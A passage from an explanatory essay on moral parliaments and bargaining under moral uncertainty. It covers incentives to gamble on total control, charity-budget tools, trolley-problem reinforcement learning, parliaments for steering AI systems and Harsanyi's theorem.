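*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* compares linear values with logarithmic ones, for which doubling a party's resources always adds the same value. Suppose two parties have one unit each and the total is about to double. With logarithmic values, a party that takes half of the new total gains 0.69, and one that takes 90% gains 1.28, so both have a strong reason to be greedy. If the total instead grows a million times larger, the gains are 13.8 and 14.4, and it would be foolish to risk the first for a chance at the second. But for a party with linear values, 90% is worth 1.8 times as much as half, however large the total is.

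So the prospect of great wealth makes compromise more attractive only to some value systems. What people want may also change as they get richer. Forethought points out that if Nash bargaining took place today, many might be content with ordinary goods that quickly lose their appeal as people get more of them. Once they had plenty of those, they would care more about whatever they value without limit. People also don't yet know what they would value after long reflection, so they may be more willing to agree on a fair procedure now than after they find out.

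Bargaining in the real world also brings threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* works out what could happen if people carried out some threats and used 1% of all resources to do so. If good and bad things count equally, the value of the future falls by at most 2 percentage points, from 100% to 99% − 1% = 98%. If the worst things are 100 times as bad as the best things are good, the value could fall to 99% − 100% = −1%.

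Laws against extortion help, but Forethought doubts that everyone would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would be stable.

### The case for gambling on total control

If someone with demanding linear values holds a tenth of all power, a peaceful division gives her a tenth of the world's resources. If she cares only about the expected amount, a 10% chance of total control is just as good, and an 11% chance is better. She may have even more reason to gamble if the alternative is majority rule, because a majority can ban whatever she values most. Forethought compares this to laws in most rich countries against MDMA and psychedelics, drugs that a minority values highly and most people don't.

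The discussion of John's essay includes a version of this argument. Someone confident in her moral view might ask why she should settle for a mediocre compromise when she could have a small chance of achieving almost all possible value. A commenter concedes that people with a lot of power may have an incentive to gamble, but replies that a race for control is wasteful and that others may punish the loser by cutting her out of any later deal.

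*Gains from Trade through Compromise*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives an example in which two opposed sides can both expect more from a compromise than from a fight. Animal welfarists want to reduce the number of suffering wild animals, and deep ecologists want to preserve nature's diversity. If they are evenly matched and total victory is worth 100 to each side, each expects 50 from a fight. They could instead remove most of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, and keep some of every species. If this compromise is worth 60 to each side, both should prefer it.

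The deal is less secure if one side is stronger. A side with a 70% chance of winning expects 70 from a fight and will refuse a deal worth 60, unless the fight would destroy more than a seventh of the prize. It may still accept a deal tilted in its favour. *How to win by concession and avoid unproductive conflict* (2009) reports economic research that found a series of small concessions can keep the peace if both sides expect more to follow. But this is harder if the stronger side is impatient or the parties can't divide what they are fighting over.

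Retaliation matters even more. Suppose someone who holds a tenth of all resources has a 5% chance of seizing everything, and trying destroys a tenth of the total whether or not she succeeds. If the others let her keep her share after a failed attempt, she expects 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 9% ≈ 13% of the original total, which is more than the 10% she has now, so she should try. If they confiscate her share when she fails, she expects only 4.5% and should not try.

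Someone with satiable values has much less reason to try to take total control. If she needs only 1% of the world's resources, she already has enough. Total control would gain her nothing, and if others retaliated, the attempt would put everything she cares about at risk. An agent with a convex utility function is the most dangerous. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* argues that such an agent can always get "a tiny sliver of a chance at conquest" by threatening catastrophe.

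Forethought gives another argument against seeking power. Suppose people's values would never converge, however long they reflected. A person with a billionth of all power might then expect the future to be worth a hundred-millionth of its value if she controlled everything. If she spent her life seeking power and increased her share a hundredfold, she would raise this to a millionth. But suppose humans, aliens and AIs would largely converge on the same values in good conditions. The future could then be much better by her standards without her controlling it. If humanity would achieve a tenth of the best possible future by surviving, raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would also add a millionth. Forethought thinks a dedicated person could raise it by more than that.

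She doesn't know which of these situations she is in, but she can usually do more good in the second, so Forethought recommends acting mainly as if she is in the second. This argument depends on how likely convergence is, which Forethought considers very uncertain. It also works only for people who start with little power. Someone who already has half the world's power can't dismiss the first situation so easily.

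### When one agent holds most of the power

This could become a practical problem if superintelligence concentrates power. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* argues that it tends to, because human labour soon becomes worthless and having the money to run AI systems matters much more. A ruler with an overwhelming advantage need not fear conflict or retaliation. The people she rules have little to trade, so moral trade does little for them either. Whether their values survive then depends almost entirely on what she wants.

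A parliament in the ruler's head could divide influence very differently from one with seats allocated by headcount. Suppose 8,000 people, about one in a million, hold some moral view. They would get a millionth of the seats by headcount, but if the ruler has 10% credence in their view, the formula may give it a tenth of the world's resources. A religion with a billion followers would get an eighth of the seats by headcount, but none in the ruler's parliament if she is certain that it is false. Her parliament helps minorities whose arguments she finds plausible, which may be what we want if she has good judgment.

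Even then, she would have to rule out a single lottery. The Nash formula permits one draw in which a linear theory with 10% credence would get nothing nine times out of ten, and there are no other rulers whose draws would even out the result. She could instead divide the resources directly or hold a separate draw for each galaxy.

The ruler also has to want a parliament. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that a dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care. If she suspected that moral arguments would change her motives, she could arrange never to hear them. Her parliament would then have few rival delegates, because rival theories would never have become plausible to her.

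A commenter on John's essay argues that a leader with total power ought to be morally uncertain, willing to deliberate and concerned about other people. If she were, acting on her own values might not be obviously worse, in expectation, than giving up influence. The commenter still thinks she should give it up, because ruling alone would be illegitimate and would probably fail. If her values were terrible, it would be easy to persuade people that democracy was better.

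This makes the parliament least useful to minorities under a dogmatic ruler, when they most need protection. A humble ruler would probably listen to others even without a parliament, although it could help her decide how much to give each view. A dogmatic ruler's parliament gives every seat to one theory, so she can follow the procedure exactly and still override everyone else's values.

A humble ruler can also become dogmatic. If her credence in a minority's view falls from 10% to zero, the view loses its seat in the parliament and any resources the ruler still controls. To protect the minority from this, she could irreversibly transfer a tenth of the resources to the people who hold the view. They could then refuse her offers, trade with others and decide for themselves what their values required, even after she stopped believing they might be right.

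## What did working models of a parliament choose?

So far the delegates have mostly faced a few options with convenient numbers. Researchers have also built versions of the parliament in software, where they had delegates divide a charity budget and trained simulated agents under several moral theories at once. They have tested some of its rules by asking volunteers which compromise they prefer.

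### Dividing a charity budget

Rethink Priorities released its Moral Parliament Tool in 2024. The user gives each worldview seats in proportion to their credence in it, then picks charitable projects and a method for deciding. The tool calculates how that parliament would divide a budget.

In the tool, a worldview is a moral theory combined with an attitude to risk. It gives an importance between 0 and 1 to each item in five categories, such as which creatures matter and whether future people count. The tool's 19 imaginary projects have profiles in the same categories. For example, a project might direct 90% of its benefits to humans and 10% to birds and mammals. If a worldview gives humans an importance of 1 and birds and mammals 0.5, the project scores 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 in that category. If only humans matter, it scores 0.9. The tool combines these scores with the project's scale, the value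 it would create if it succeeded and all its benefits counted fully. It then adjusts for the chance that the project fails, backfires or does far better than expected.

The methods include the favourite-theory rule, MEC, the moral marketplace, Nash bargaining and several kinds of voting. Their results depend heavily on the settings. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a supplement to the tool, explains that under approval voting a delegate supports any division of the money that is worth at least 80% as much to her as her ideal one. By default, a project's value rises with the square root of its funding. So if a worldview values only one project, its delegates approve any division that gives the project at least 64% of the money, because √0.64 = 0.8. Two such worldviews with different favourites cannot approve the same division at this threshold, but if the user lowers it to 70%,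 both approve an even split, because √0.5 is about 0.71.

By default, Nash bargaining in the tool uses the marketplace's fallback, under which deals are rare. Rethink Priorities suggests that two worldviews will usually pool their money for a third project only if each thinks it at least half as good as its favourite. The threshold is half because there are two equal parties. With ten equal parties it would fall to a tenth, but all ten would have to think the joint project at least that good. The tool also can't model deals across time. Rethink Priorities thinks that wagers about how the world will turn out, like Tom and Eve's, may be among the most common moral bargains, so the tool probably understates how often delegates could find a deal.

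In one test, the team modelled the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. In a 2019 survey, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, so the team gave two thirds of the seats to utilitarians of various kinds. The seats therefore reflect how many people support each theory rather than how confident anyone is in it. The delegates divided money among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophe prevention.

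The favourite-theory rule, which counts only the largest worldview, strongly favoured preventing catastrophes. MEC divided the money between shrimp welfare and AI projects, each of which has enormous stakes according to some worldviews. Ranked-choice voting, which eliminates the least popular project each round, gave everything to shrimp welfare, so a worldview on which shrimp don't matter got nothing, however many seats it had. Approval voting spread the money but gave surprisingly little to standard global health projects. The marketplace and Nash bargaining gave nearly the same result and spread the money most widely.

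### How much depends on the scores?

One of the imaginary projects, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of existential threats in order to win support for safety laws. Its default scale is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project. Even so, it does poorly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting when all worldviews have equal seats. If its scale is ten times larger, MEC and Nash bargaining both favour it, but approval voting still doesn't.

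The Nash bargaining result changes because only one project's value grows, which alters how a worldview compares that project with the others. Multiplying all of a theory's values by ten would leave the result unchanged. On a worldview that counts only people alive now, the value of the distant future makes no difference, so the fund's score stays the same.

Our uncertainty about the long-run future is much larger than a factor of ten. Rethink Priorities handled this partly by choosing default scales that made each worldview's ranking of the projects look intuitive. That is reasonable in a teaching tool, but it means a sensible-looking allocation is no evidence that the scores are right. The team discussed the settings for many hours and found it hard to agree. With a high enough scale, even Artists Without Borders, a token arts project, comes first on almost every worldview.

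The tool's models of deontological worldviews are the least reliable. Its Kantian delegate gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, values only justice and equity, and strongly avoids risk. Rethink Priorities concedes that real deontologists may care about what is permissible rather than how much value an option has, and that they might behave differently in a parliament. The tool can show how the outcome changes when the scores stay fixed and the method changes, but not what a Kantian would accept.

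### Chickens, fish, shrimp and insects

The team later used the tool to study the narrower question of how a funder should divide money among farmed chickens, fish, shrimp and insects. The worldviews differ in their attitudes to risk and in their estimates of each animal's welfare range, which is how much better or worse its life can go compared with a human's. One set of estimates draws on many kinds of evidence, while a second, much lower set uses only features of the nervous system, such as the number of neurons. Multiplying each welfare range by the number of animals that $1 million would affect gives a rough idea of the stakes.

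| | Animals affected per $1 million | Stakes using the broad estimates | Stakes using the neural estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 50 million | 23 million | 1.9 million |
| Fish | 5 million | 1.7 million | 4,200 |
| Shrimp | 1.5 billion | 300 million | 1.3 million |
| Insects | 1 billion | 200 million | 570,000 |

The tool also adjusts for the chance that a project fails or that the animals aren't sentient. After these adjustments, worldviews with the broad estimates strongly favour shrimp and insects, and those with the neural estimates strongly favour chickens. The team gave every worldview the same number of delegates and compared the methods.

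| Method | Result | Worldviews that lose |
|---|---|---|
| Moral marketplace | Some money for all four groups | None, since each spends its own share |
| Nash bargaining | The fish money goes to the other three groups | None, since all gain from the deal |
| Approval voting | Similar to Nash bargaining | None loses everything |
| Maximin | Everything to chickens | Those with the broad estimates |
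| Borda or ranked-choice voting | Everything to shrimp | Those with the neural estimates |

Maximin picks the option whose lowest score on any worldview is highest. The neural estimates give every group of animals its lowest score, so they determine the result. On the first table's figures, chickens beat shrimp by 1.9 million to 1.3 million, although the broad estimates imply that chickens matter less than a tenth as much as shrimp. MEC would choose shrimp on these figures, because the broad estimates are larger and dominate the average. With equal credence in the two sets of estimates, shrimp average about 151 million and chickens 12 million.

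Under the Borda rule, the size of a win doesn't matter. On the first table's figures, shrimp rank above three groups by the broad estimates and two by the neural ones, for a total of five. Chickens rank above one group by the broad estimates and three by the neural ones, for a total of four. The worldviews that favour chickens therefore get none of the money. This is partly because the tool lets delegates vote only on single recipients under both the Borda rule and ranked-choice voting. If delegates could vote on ways of splitting the money, they might find one that both sides ranked highly.

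Nash bargaining ends the funding for fish, and no delegate objects, because fish rank last by both sets of estimates. The delegates represent worldviews, not animals, so if every worldview's estimate for fish is too low, bargaining does not correct the mistake.

### Agents trained on trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman had already tried two voting rules on simulated agents in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021). In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Ecoffet and Lehman gave each moral theory its own reward and used the theories' votes to decide what a single agent should do in a small grid containing a runaway trolley.

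Their first rule, Nash voting, is named after the Nash equilibrium, the kind of outcome Diffractor proposes as a fallback. It doesn't use the Nash bargaining solution. Each theory has the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions over a series of decisions. The program multiplies each theory's votes by the agent's credence in that theory, and the action with the highest total wins. Each theory learns to spend its budget to best serve its own aims.

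In the simplest version, the trolley will hit up to ten people unless the agent diverts it onto a track with one person. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes. Whichever theory had more credence won, however many people were in danger, because neither had a later decision to save votes for and each used all its votes. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and didn't know how many people the second would threaten, the theories sometimes saved votes for it, and the number of people in danger began to affect the outcome. This fits the argument that a minority theory needs other decisions to bargain over.

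A second version added a compromise.

| | Push a large man in front of the trolley | Divert the trolley towards two people | Do nothing, with ten people on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is a compromise, since it is nearly the best option for utilitarianism and far better than pushing the man for deontology. Apart from minor glitches, Nash voting never chose it and instead always gave the theory with slightly more credence its first choice. When Ecoffet and Lehman then trained the theories without advance information about which opponent they would face, the agent sometimes chose the compromise. Bostrom's delegates also compromise partly because they lack information, in their case about how the parliament counts votes.

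Under the second rule, variance voting, each theory votes according to its actual values. This is MEC with the normalization that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend. If we rescale the values in the table by their spread in this one choice, diverting the trolley wins whenever the agent's credence in utilitarianism is between about 23% and 88%. In the experiments, where the program averaged the spread over many situations, variance voting also selected the compromise, and its choices depended on the number of people in danger.

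But an option that neither theory would choose can change the result, as the migraine research did for Abdullah. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. Suppose five people are on the main track and one on the other, and we again rescale using only the current choice. The agent diverts the trolley if her credence in utilitarianism is above 50% without the button, but she needs about 89% with it. Nash voting didn't have this problem in the experiments.

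Ecoffet and Lehman also show that splitting a theory in two can reverse the result if each theory's vote budget equals the agent's credence in it. Casting v votes uses v² of the budget, so utilitarianism, with 60% credence, can cast √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes. Deontology, with 40%, can cast only √0.4 ≈ 0.63, so it loses. If we split deontology into two versions with 20% each that agree about the trolley, together they can cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes, and they win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and then multiplying its votes by the agent's credence in it.

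They decided against lotteries because an agent may make very many choices. If she draws a new theory at each of 1,000 steps, a theory with 0.1% credence has about a 63% chance of being drawn at least once, and acting on it once could be enough to do something irreversible. A single draw before the agent starts work would reduce the risk, but many developers might each hold a draw, and each would need another whenever their credences changed.

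These agents acted in tiny grids, and each result comes from a single training run. Some of the Nash voting runs never stabilized. Ecoffet and Lehman also chose the theories' payoffs, including the −4 for pushing the man, so the experiments compare voting rules and are not evidence about whether anyone should push him.

### Do people prefer the sum or the product?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose between the two kinds of formula without showing them any formulas. Participants imagined that a health department was considering three proposals that would affect three equally large groups, and they chose the "best compromise". In one case, one proposal saved the groups $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit, and another saved each group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has a far larger product (132,651 against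 10,201).

Moore and colleagues ran four versions, each with 102 US adults. One version showed only the numbers, and the others added one or two charts. Each version produced 216 answers to cases in which the sum and the product favoured different proposals. With numbers alone, participants chose the proposal with the largest product 116 times, compared with 72 expected from random guessing, and the one with the largest sum 37 times. In each version with charts, they chose the largest product between 145 and 165 times.

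The product also did better than maximin and a version of the sum that penalizes inequality. But the participants who saw only numbers may not have understood the task well. When the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, only 56 of their 132 answers matched it, compared with 44 expected from guessing. When participants saw charts, between 85 and 100 answers matched it.

This is good evidence that people dislike a compromise that leaves one group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence for a bargain among moral theories. The groups consisted of people, who can suffer or feel cheated, unlike theories. The gains within each case were also all in the same unit, such as dollars or days of waiting, so nobody faced the problem of intertheoretic comparison. Moore and colleagues note that the same formulas could apply to a person torn between moral theories, but they didn't test that.

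The choice between the two rules may also matter less often than philosophers' examples suggest. When Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing collections of moral judgments, the rules disagreed in 15% of cases in one collection and about 1% in each of the other two. Moore and colleagues also gave the main task to GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the product even more than people did, but it often failed to choose the proposal when both rules selected the same one.

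### Ranking theories and adjusting credences

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, rank moral theories by priority, with ties allowed, instead of assigning them credences. For each way an action could turn out, their planning program checks whether the agent could regret violating a theory because another action would have been less likely to violate it. The program looks for a plan with the lowest probability of such regret.

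Kolker and colleagues use the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits for his next delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected value of −5 and waiting has one of −8.4, so utilitarianism favours the theft, although a duty not to steal forbids it. They exclude randomized plans, partly because randomness may be unacceptable in moral decisions. This rules out the lotteries that give a minority theory a chance of determining the outcome under Nash bargaining. In a strict priority ranking, a lower theory matters only when the theories above it don't settle the choice.

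Szabo and Modgil keep credences but let them vary from action to action. In their example, a robot in a burning hospital can save either a store of scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. The robot starts with 60% credence in act utilitarianism (judging each act by its consequences) and 40% in two-level utilitarianism (following simple rules where it has them and calculating consequences otherwise).

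The robot has too little computing power to predict consequences well, so it divides a theory's credence by ten wherever the theory relies on such predictions, then rescales the credences to total 100%. Both theories rely on predictions for the left room, so their credences stay at 60% and 40%. For the right room, two-level utilitarianism has a simple rule about saving lives, so its credence isn't divided and rises from 40% to about 87%, while the other theory's falls to about 13%.

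| | Value of left room | Credence used for left room | Value of right room | Credence used for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 60% | 0 | 13% |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 40% | 3 | 87% |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.2 | | 2.6 | |

Both theories prefer the left room, but the robot goes right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does too. Ordinary MEC can't violate this principle because it uses the same credences for every option, but Szabo and Modgil prove that MEC can violate it if the context can change the credences separately for each action.

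They argue that the result is a form of Simpson's paradox and not necessarily a flaw. A university can admit women at a higher rate than men in every department and still admit them at a lower rate overall, if women apply more often to the departments that reject most applicants. But the robot's choice depends on where a theory sets its zero point, which is arbitrary. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's values, the theory still prefers the left room by 1 point, but the left room then scores 1 and the right room 0, so the robot goes left. With fixed credences, moving a theory's zero point never changes the choice. The robot's credence in a moral theory shouldn't fall just because its computer is slow, so it would be safer to let its doubts about its predictions affect the predictions instead.

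### Parliaments for steering AI systems

Some writers have proposed using a parliament to keep powerful AI systems from pursuing one moral theory to an extreme. A utilitarian delegate might want to replace humans with happier digital minds, while a Kantian delegate might forbid killing humans but care little about their happiness. The two could agree to keep humans alive and make their lives go well.

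*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) describes a system of this kind with delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate consists of three AI models. One writes an answer to a moral question, another revises the other delegates' answers, and the third scores answers from 0 to 1 by how well they fit the delegate's theory. The revising model is rewarded for producing answers that fit its own theory and that the other delegates score highly. The system then picks the revised answer with the highest credence-weighted total score. This final step is MEC on a scale from 0 to 1, so any bargaining has to happen in the revisions.

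Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring. They gave three chatbots 40 examples with scores chosen by people, then asked them to score 20 more answers separately for each theory. For comparison, the same chatbots gave each answer a single score without seeing the examples. The table shows the total squared difference between the chatbots' scores and the human scores.

| | One score for all three theories | A separate score for each theory |
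|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 |
| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 |
| ChatGPT | 10.6 | 3.78 |

Ouwerx and colleagues present this as strong evidence that the separate scores are better aligned with human ethics, but the comparison was very uneven. In one of their examples, the answer that it is acceptable to lie to prevent greater harm scores 0 for deontology, 1 for utilitarianism and 0.3 for virtue ethics. No single number can match all three, and even the best one, 0.43, has a total squared error of about 0.53. The single-score chatbots also had no examples to learn from.

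The human scores weren't consistent either. The answer that one should always keep a promise, even if something more important comes up, appears twice in the examples in almost identical wording, but it scores 0.8 for virtue ethics the first time and 0.6 the second. A chatbot that matched these scores perfectly would have learned three people's impressions of virtue ethics. The test therefore shows that chatbots can imitate scores, but the delegates never revised an answer or reached a compromise.

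In other projects, delegates represent people instead of theories. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that has a language model list everyone involved in a situation, work out what each person would consent to, and treat the imagined agreement as the moral answer. Because one model imagines all the bargainers, the people involved have no more control over their delegates than a religion's followers have over its delegate in an agent's parliament.

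*Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of real people. Each agent starts from the views of the person it represents and can take part when that person is absent. On such a platform, a value system gets a delegate because someone who holds it asks for one, even if everyone else is certain it is wrong.

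## Is the parliament itself a fixed goal?

An agent who adopts a moral parliament could be committing herself to any of three things. She could fix an outcome, such as half of her money going to each of two causes. She could fix the weights, so that two theories always count equally but what she does depends on her options. Or she could fix only the procedure, so that the weights follow her credences and change as she learns. If she fixes the outcome or the weights, she won't adjust even after she becomes convinced that one of the theories is false. If she fixes only the procedure, she will respond to what she learns about the theories, but she will keep using the procedure even if the procedure itself is mistaken.

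### One deal to end all deals

A commenter on Dai's (2014) post about trading votes between possible universes pointed out that if the delegates can make deals, they could agree on a single goal for the agent to follow from then on. This would end her moral uncertainty, at least formally. The commenter thought this would be a good idea only if the goal took account of later discoveries. The delegates should therefore agree on where resources will go after each possible discovery, instead of redistributing them unconditionally.

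Another reply was that the delegates may not want such a flexible goal. When Tom's and Eve's theories trade votes, both sides want Tom's theory to lose its influence if the universe turns out to be small. A third commenter thought any parliament that decides everything at once would face a difficulty because the agent may later change her mind about ethics. The delegates would have to plan for every way her credences could change and weight each by its probability.

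### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem that Hänni and Popper used against Nash bargaining is one that Harsanyi proved in 1955 about groups of people. Applied to moral theories, it has three conditions:

- Every theory ranks gambles by their expected value.
- The agent also ranks gambles by their expected value, on some scale of her own.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another according to every theory, the agent ranks it at least as high.

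It follows that the agent's own value for any option a is

U(a) = c₀ + c₁u₁(a) + c₂u₂(a) + … + cₙuₙ(a)

Here uᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a according to theory i. The weights c₁ to cₙ are nonnegative and the same in every decision.

The proof begins with two gambles that are equally good according to every theory. The third condition applies to them in both directions, so the agent must rank them equally. Her value for a gamble therefore depends only on the values the theories give it. Each theory's value for a coin toss between two gambles is halfway between its values for the gambles. Because the agent ranks gambles by expected value, her value for the toss is likewise halfway between her own values for them. The same holds for any other odds, so her value must be a constant plus a weighted sum of the theories' values. The weights needn't be negative, because she never goes against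 a preference that all the theories share.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The favourite-theory rule meets the conditions with a weight of 1 for one theory and 0 for the rest, and MEC meets them with credences as weights. Hänni and Popper note that we can describe any agent who meets the conditions as following MEC if we choose the scales to fit. A weight of 0.3 could mean 30% credence in a theory, or 10% credence in a theory whose stakes are three times as high. The agent's choices, taken together, fit a single fixed ranking of gambles, even if she never calculates a sum or thinks of herself as having one goal.

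One can reject the conditions. Absolute prohibitions violate the first. Szabo and Modgil give a reason to doubt the third, since an agent whose credences vary with the context may go against a preference that all her theories share. But rejecting the third is a serious concession, because such an agent does something she would think worse whichever of her theories was true.

Nash bargaining violates the second condition because it can favour a coin toss between two options over either option. This lets a parliament avoid having a single goal, but the parliament will sometimes make a wasteful series of bargains. The delegates can avoid this waste by bargaining once over everything, but the result then maximizes some weighted sum of the theories' values, so the agent has a single goal.

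Take Jenny, who had to decide about a killing and a donation. With 90% credence in total utilitarianism and 10% in common-sense morality, a joint bargain leads her to let the two people die and give to extinction prevention, a combination worth 9 on each theory. An agent who counted total utilitarianism nine times as much as common-sense morality would do the same. For that agent, this option scores 9 × 9 + 9 = 90, and the next best, killing the one person and making the same donation, scores 9 × 10 − 10 = 80. A Nash parliament is therefore either wasteful across decisions or, if it bargains over all of them together, hard to tell apart from an agent with one goal.

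### Weights as wishes and weights as credences

Having one goal needn't make an agent dogmatic. Suppose Ann and Beth each give two moral theories equal weight. On a common scale, their three options score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) under the two theories. Both choose the compromise, because its weighted average is 0.7 and that of each extreme option is 0.5.

Ann's only ultimate goal is for the two theories to count equally. Beth wants to do whatever is right and thinks each theory has a 50% chance of being true. Both can take an ethics course that will leave them 90% confident in one of the theories, and it is equally likely to be either one. Afterwards, they would choose the option that is best according to that theory.

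Beth expects this option to be worth 0.9, compared with 0.7 for the compromise, so she should take the course. By Ann's present standards, the option is worth only 0.5, so she should avoid the course or make sure it doesn't change her behaviour. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't distinguish Ann from Beth because it covers only choices made with unchanged credences. A parliament has a fixed goal in the worrying sense if its weights are like Ann's rather than Beth's.

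### Letting the weights follow the evidence

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities of events. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that when people disagree about these probabilities, fixed weights can be worse for everyone than weights that change.

In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. But a robot that gives their preferences fixed weights has no reason to follow it, because the colour doesn't affect how much either of them enjoys the cake.

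Critch and Russell prove that the robot should change the weights as it learns. After each observation, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to it. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3.

Hänni and Popper use a later version of this result for moral theories. Their theories agree about ordinary facts but predict different moral intuitions in the agent. For example, a theory on which animals don't matter might predict that she would feel no guilt after killing one. Suppose she has equal credence in this theory and in one that counts animals, and asks herself whether eating meat is wrong. The intuition that it is wrong has a 20% chance under the first theory and an 80% chance under the second. If she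 has the intuition, Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating on evidence, changes her credences to 20% and 80%.

She shouldn't update again each time she has the same intuition. Hänni and Popper imagine that she first feels it would be wrong to eat meat for dinner and later feels the same about a late-night snack. A defender of the first theory can attribute both feelings to one faulty intuition, so the second feeling adds little evidence. How much independent evidence her intuitions can provide is an open question.

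Under this rule, the agent still has a single goal in a sense. Critch and Russell show that a plan that can't be improved for one person without making it worse for another is also the best plan for a single agent who believes that a weighted coin toss has already decided whose beliefs and values are the real ones. This is close to what Dai's commenter had in mind, a single goal that takes account of later discoveries, like Beth's rather than Ann's. But the starting weights are fixed, and a theory that starts at zero stays there, because multiplying zero by any probability gives zero.

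### Would the delegates let the agent learn?

When the agent's credences change, she has to reassign the seats. Newberry and Ord mostly set this process aside. They treat the parliament as if it appeared in mid-session whenever a decision came up, and they leave open when it should repeal earlier policies. Lloyd extends the rule about outdated evidence to outdated credences. If the agent moves most of her credence from one theory to a new one, the first theory's delegate loses much of what the other delegates had promised.

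The delegates may not welcome an inquiry that could change the agent's credences. Suppose the agent has 50% credence in each of two theories, and an inquiry will change this to 90% and 10% or to 10% and 90%, with equal probability. Each theory's delegate controls a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The table shows what the inquiry is worth to a delegate, depending on how she values her share and what she expects.

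| How the delegate values her share | No inquiry | Inquiry, if she expects even odds | Inquiry, if she is sure her theory is true | Inquiry, if she is sure it will be vindicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Square root | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Satiable: 30% is enough | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Suppose both delegates value a share of the seats at its square root and think the inquiry is equally likely to favour either theory. Both then prefer to keep the seats fixed, which has an expected value of 0.71 for each, against 0.63 for the inquiry. An agent who respected their unanimous wish would never learn more about ethics. If each delegate is instead sure that the inquiry will vindicate her own theory, much as Alice and Bob both expect to win the cake, both favour the inquiry, which they now value at 0.95 against 0.71.

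A delegate can be sure that her theory is true without being sure that the inquiry will support it. If the agent's final confidence of 90% is well calibrated, the theory that comes out ahead is true 90% of the time. A delegate who is sure of her theory therefore expects a 90% share with probability 0.9 and a 10% share with probability 0.1. Her expected utility on the square-root scale is 0.89, so she still favours the inquiry.

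This seems a reasonable thing for a delegate to believe. Under MEC, too, we work out what an inquiry would be worth on each theory if that theory were true, and then average the results. The belief also leads delegates to treat real inquiry differently from persuasion. Suppose the agent could instead hear a brilliant speaker who tosses a coin to decide which theory to defend. Whether a theory is true makes no difference to its chances, so every delegate expects even odds, and the square-root delegates rightly refuse.

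But a delegate with satiable values resists even a good inquiry, because she already has all she needs and the inquiry has a 10% chance of leaving her with a third of what she needs. She prefers to keep her seats even though she is certain that her theory is true. If the delegates can veto an inquiry, a theory with modest demands may therefore become the hardest to test.

In Lloyd's example, an agent with equal credence in two theories can pay an infallible oracle to tell her which is true. Without the oracle, the theories' delegates will agree on a compromise worth 900 to each. If the oracle endorses one theory, that theory's delegate will get 1,000 minus the oracle's fee. Each delegate is sure that the oracle will endorse her theory, so both agree to pay any fee below 100. Under MEC, 100 is also the most the agent should pay. If the delegates thought the two answers equally likely, they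 would refuse even a free oracle unless the other theory's favourite option was worth at least 800 to them.

Plant is less confident that bargaining can account for the value of moral information. In one of Plant's cases, a philanthropist has 40% credence in a theory that favours AI safety and 60% in one that favours reducing poverty. She suspects that studying moral philosophy would leave her with 50% in each. One delegate can only gain from this and the other can only lose, so they disagree about whether she should study. (Plant says that the AI safety delegate would lose, but that delegate's share would rise from 40% to 50%.)

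The case is unusual, because someone who expects good evidence to bring her to 50% should already be at 50%. If her credences are coherent, her current credence equals the average of the credences she might end up with. So a delegate who shares the agent's expectations and has linear values has no reason to object to study.

Plant suggests adding some undecided delegates, who would gain from forming a view. But these delegates would have to know how to vote while undecided, which is the agent's original problem.

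### Steering the inquiry

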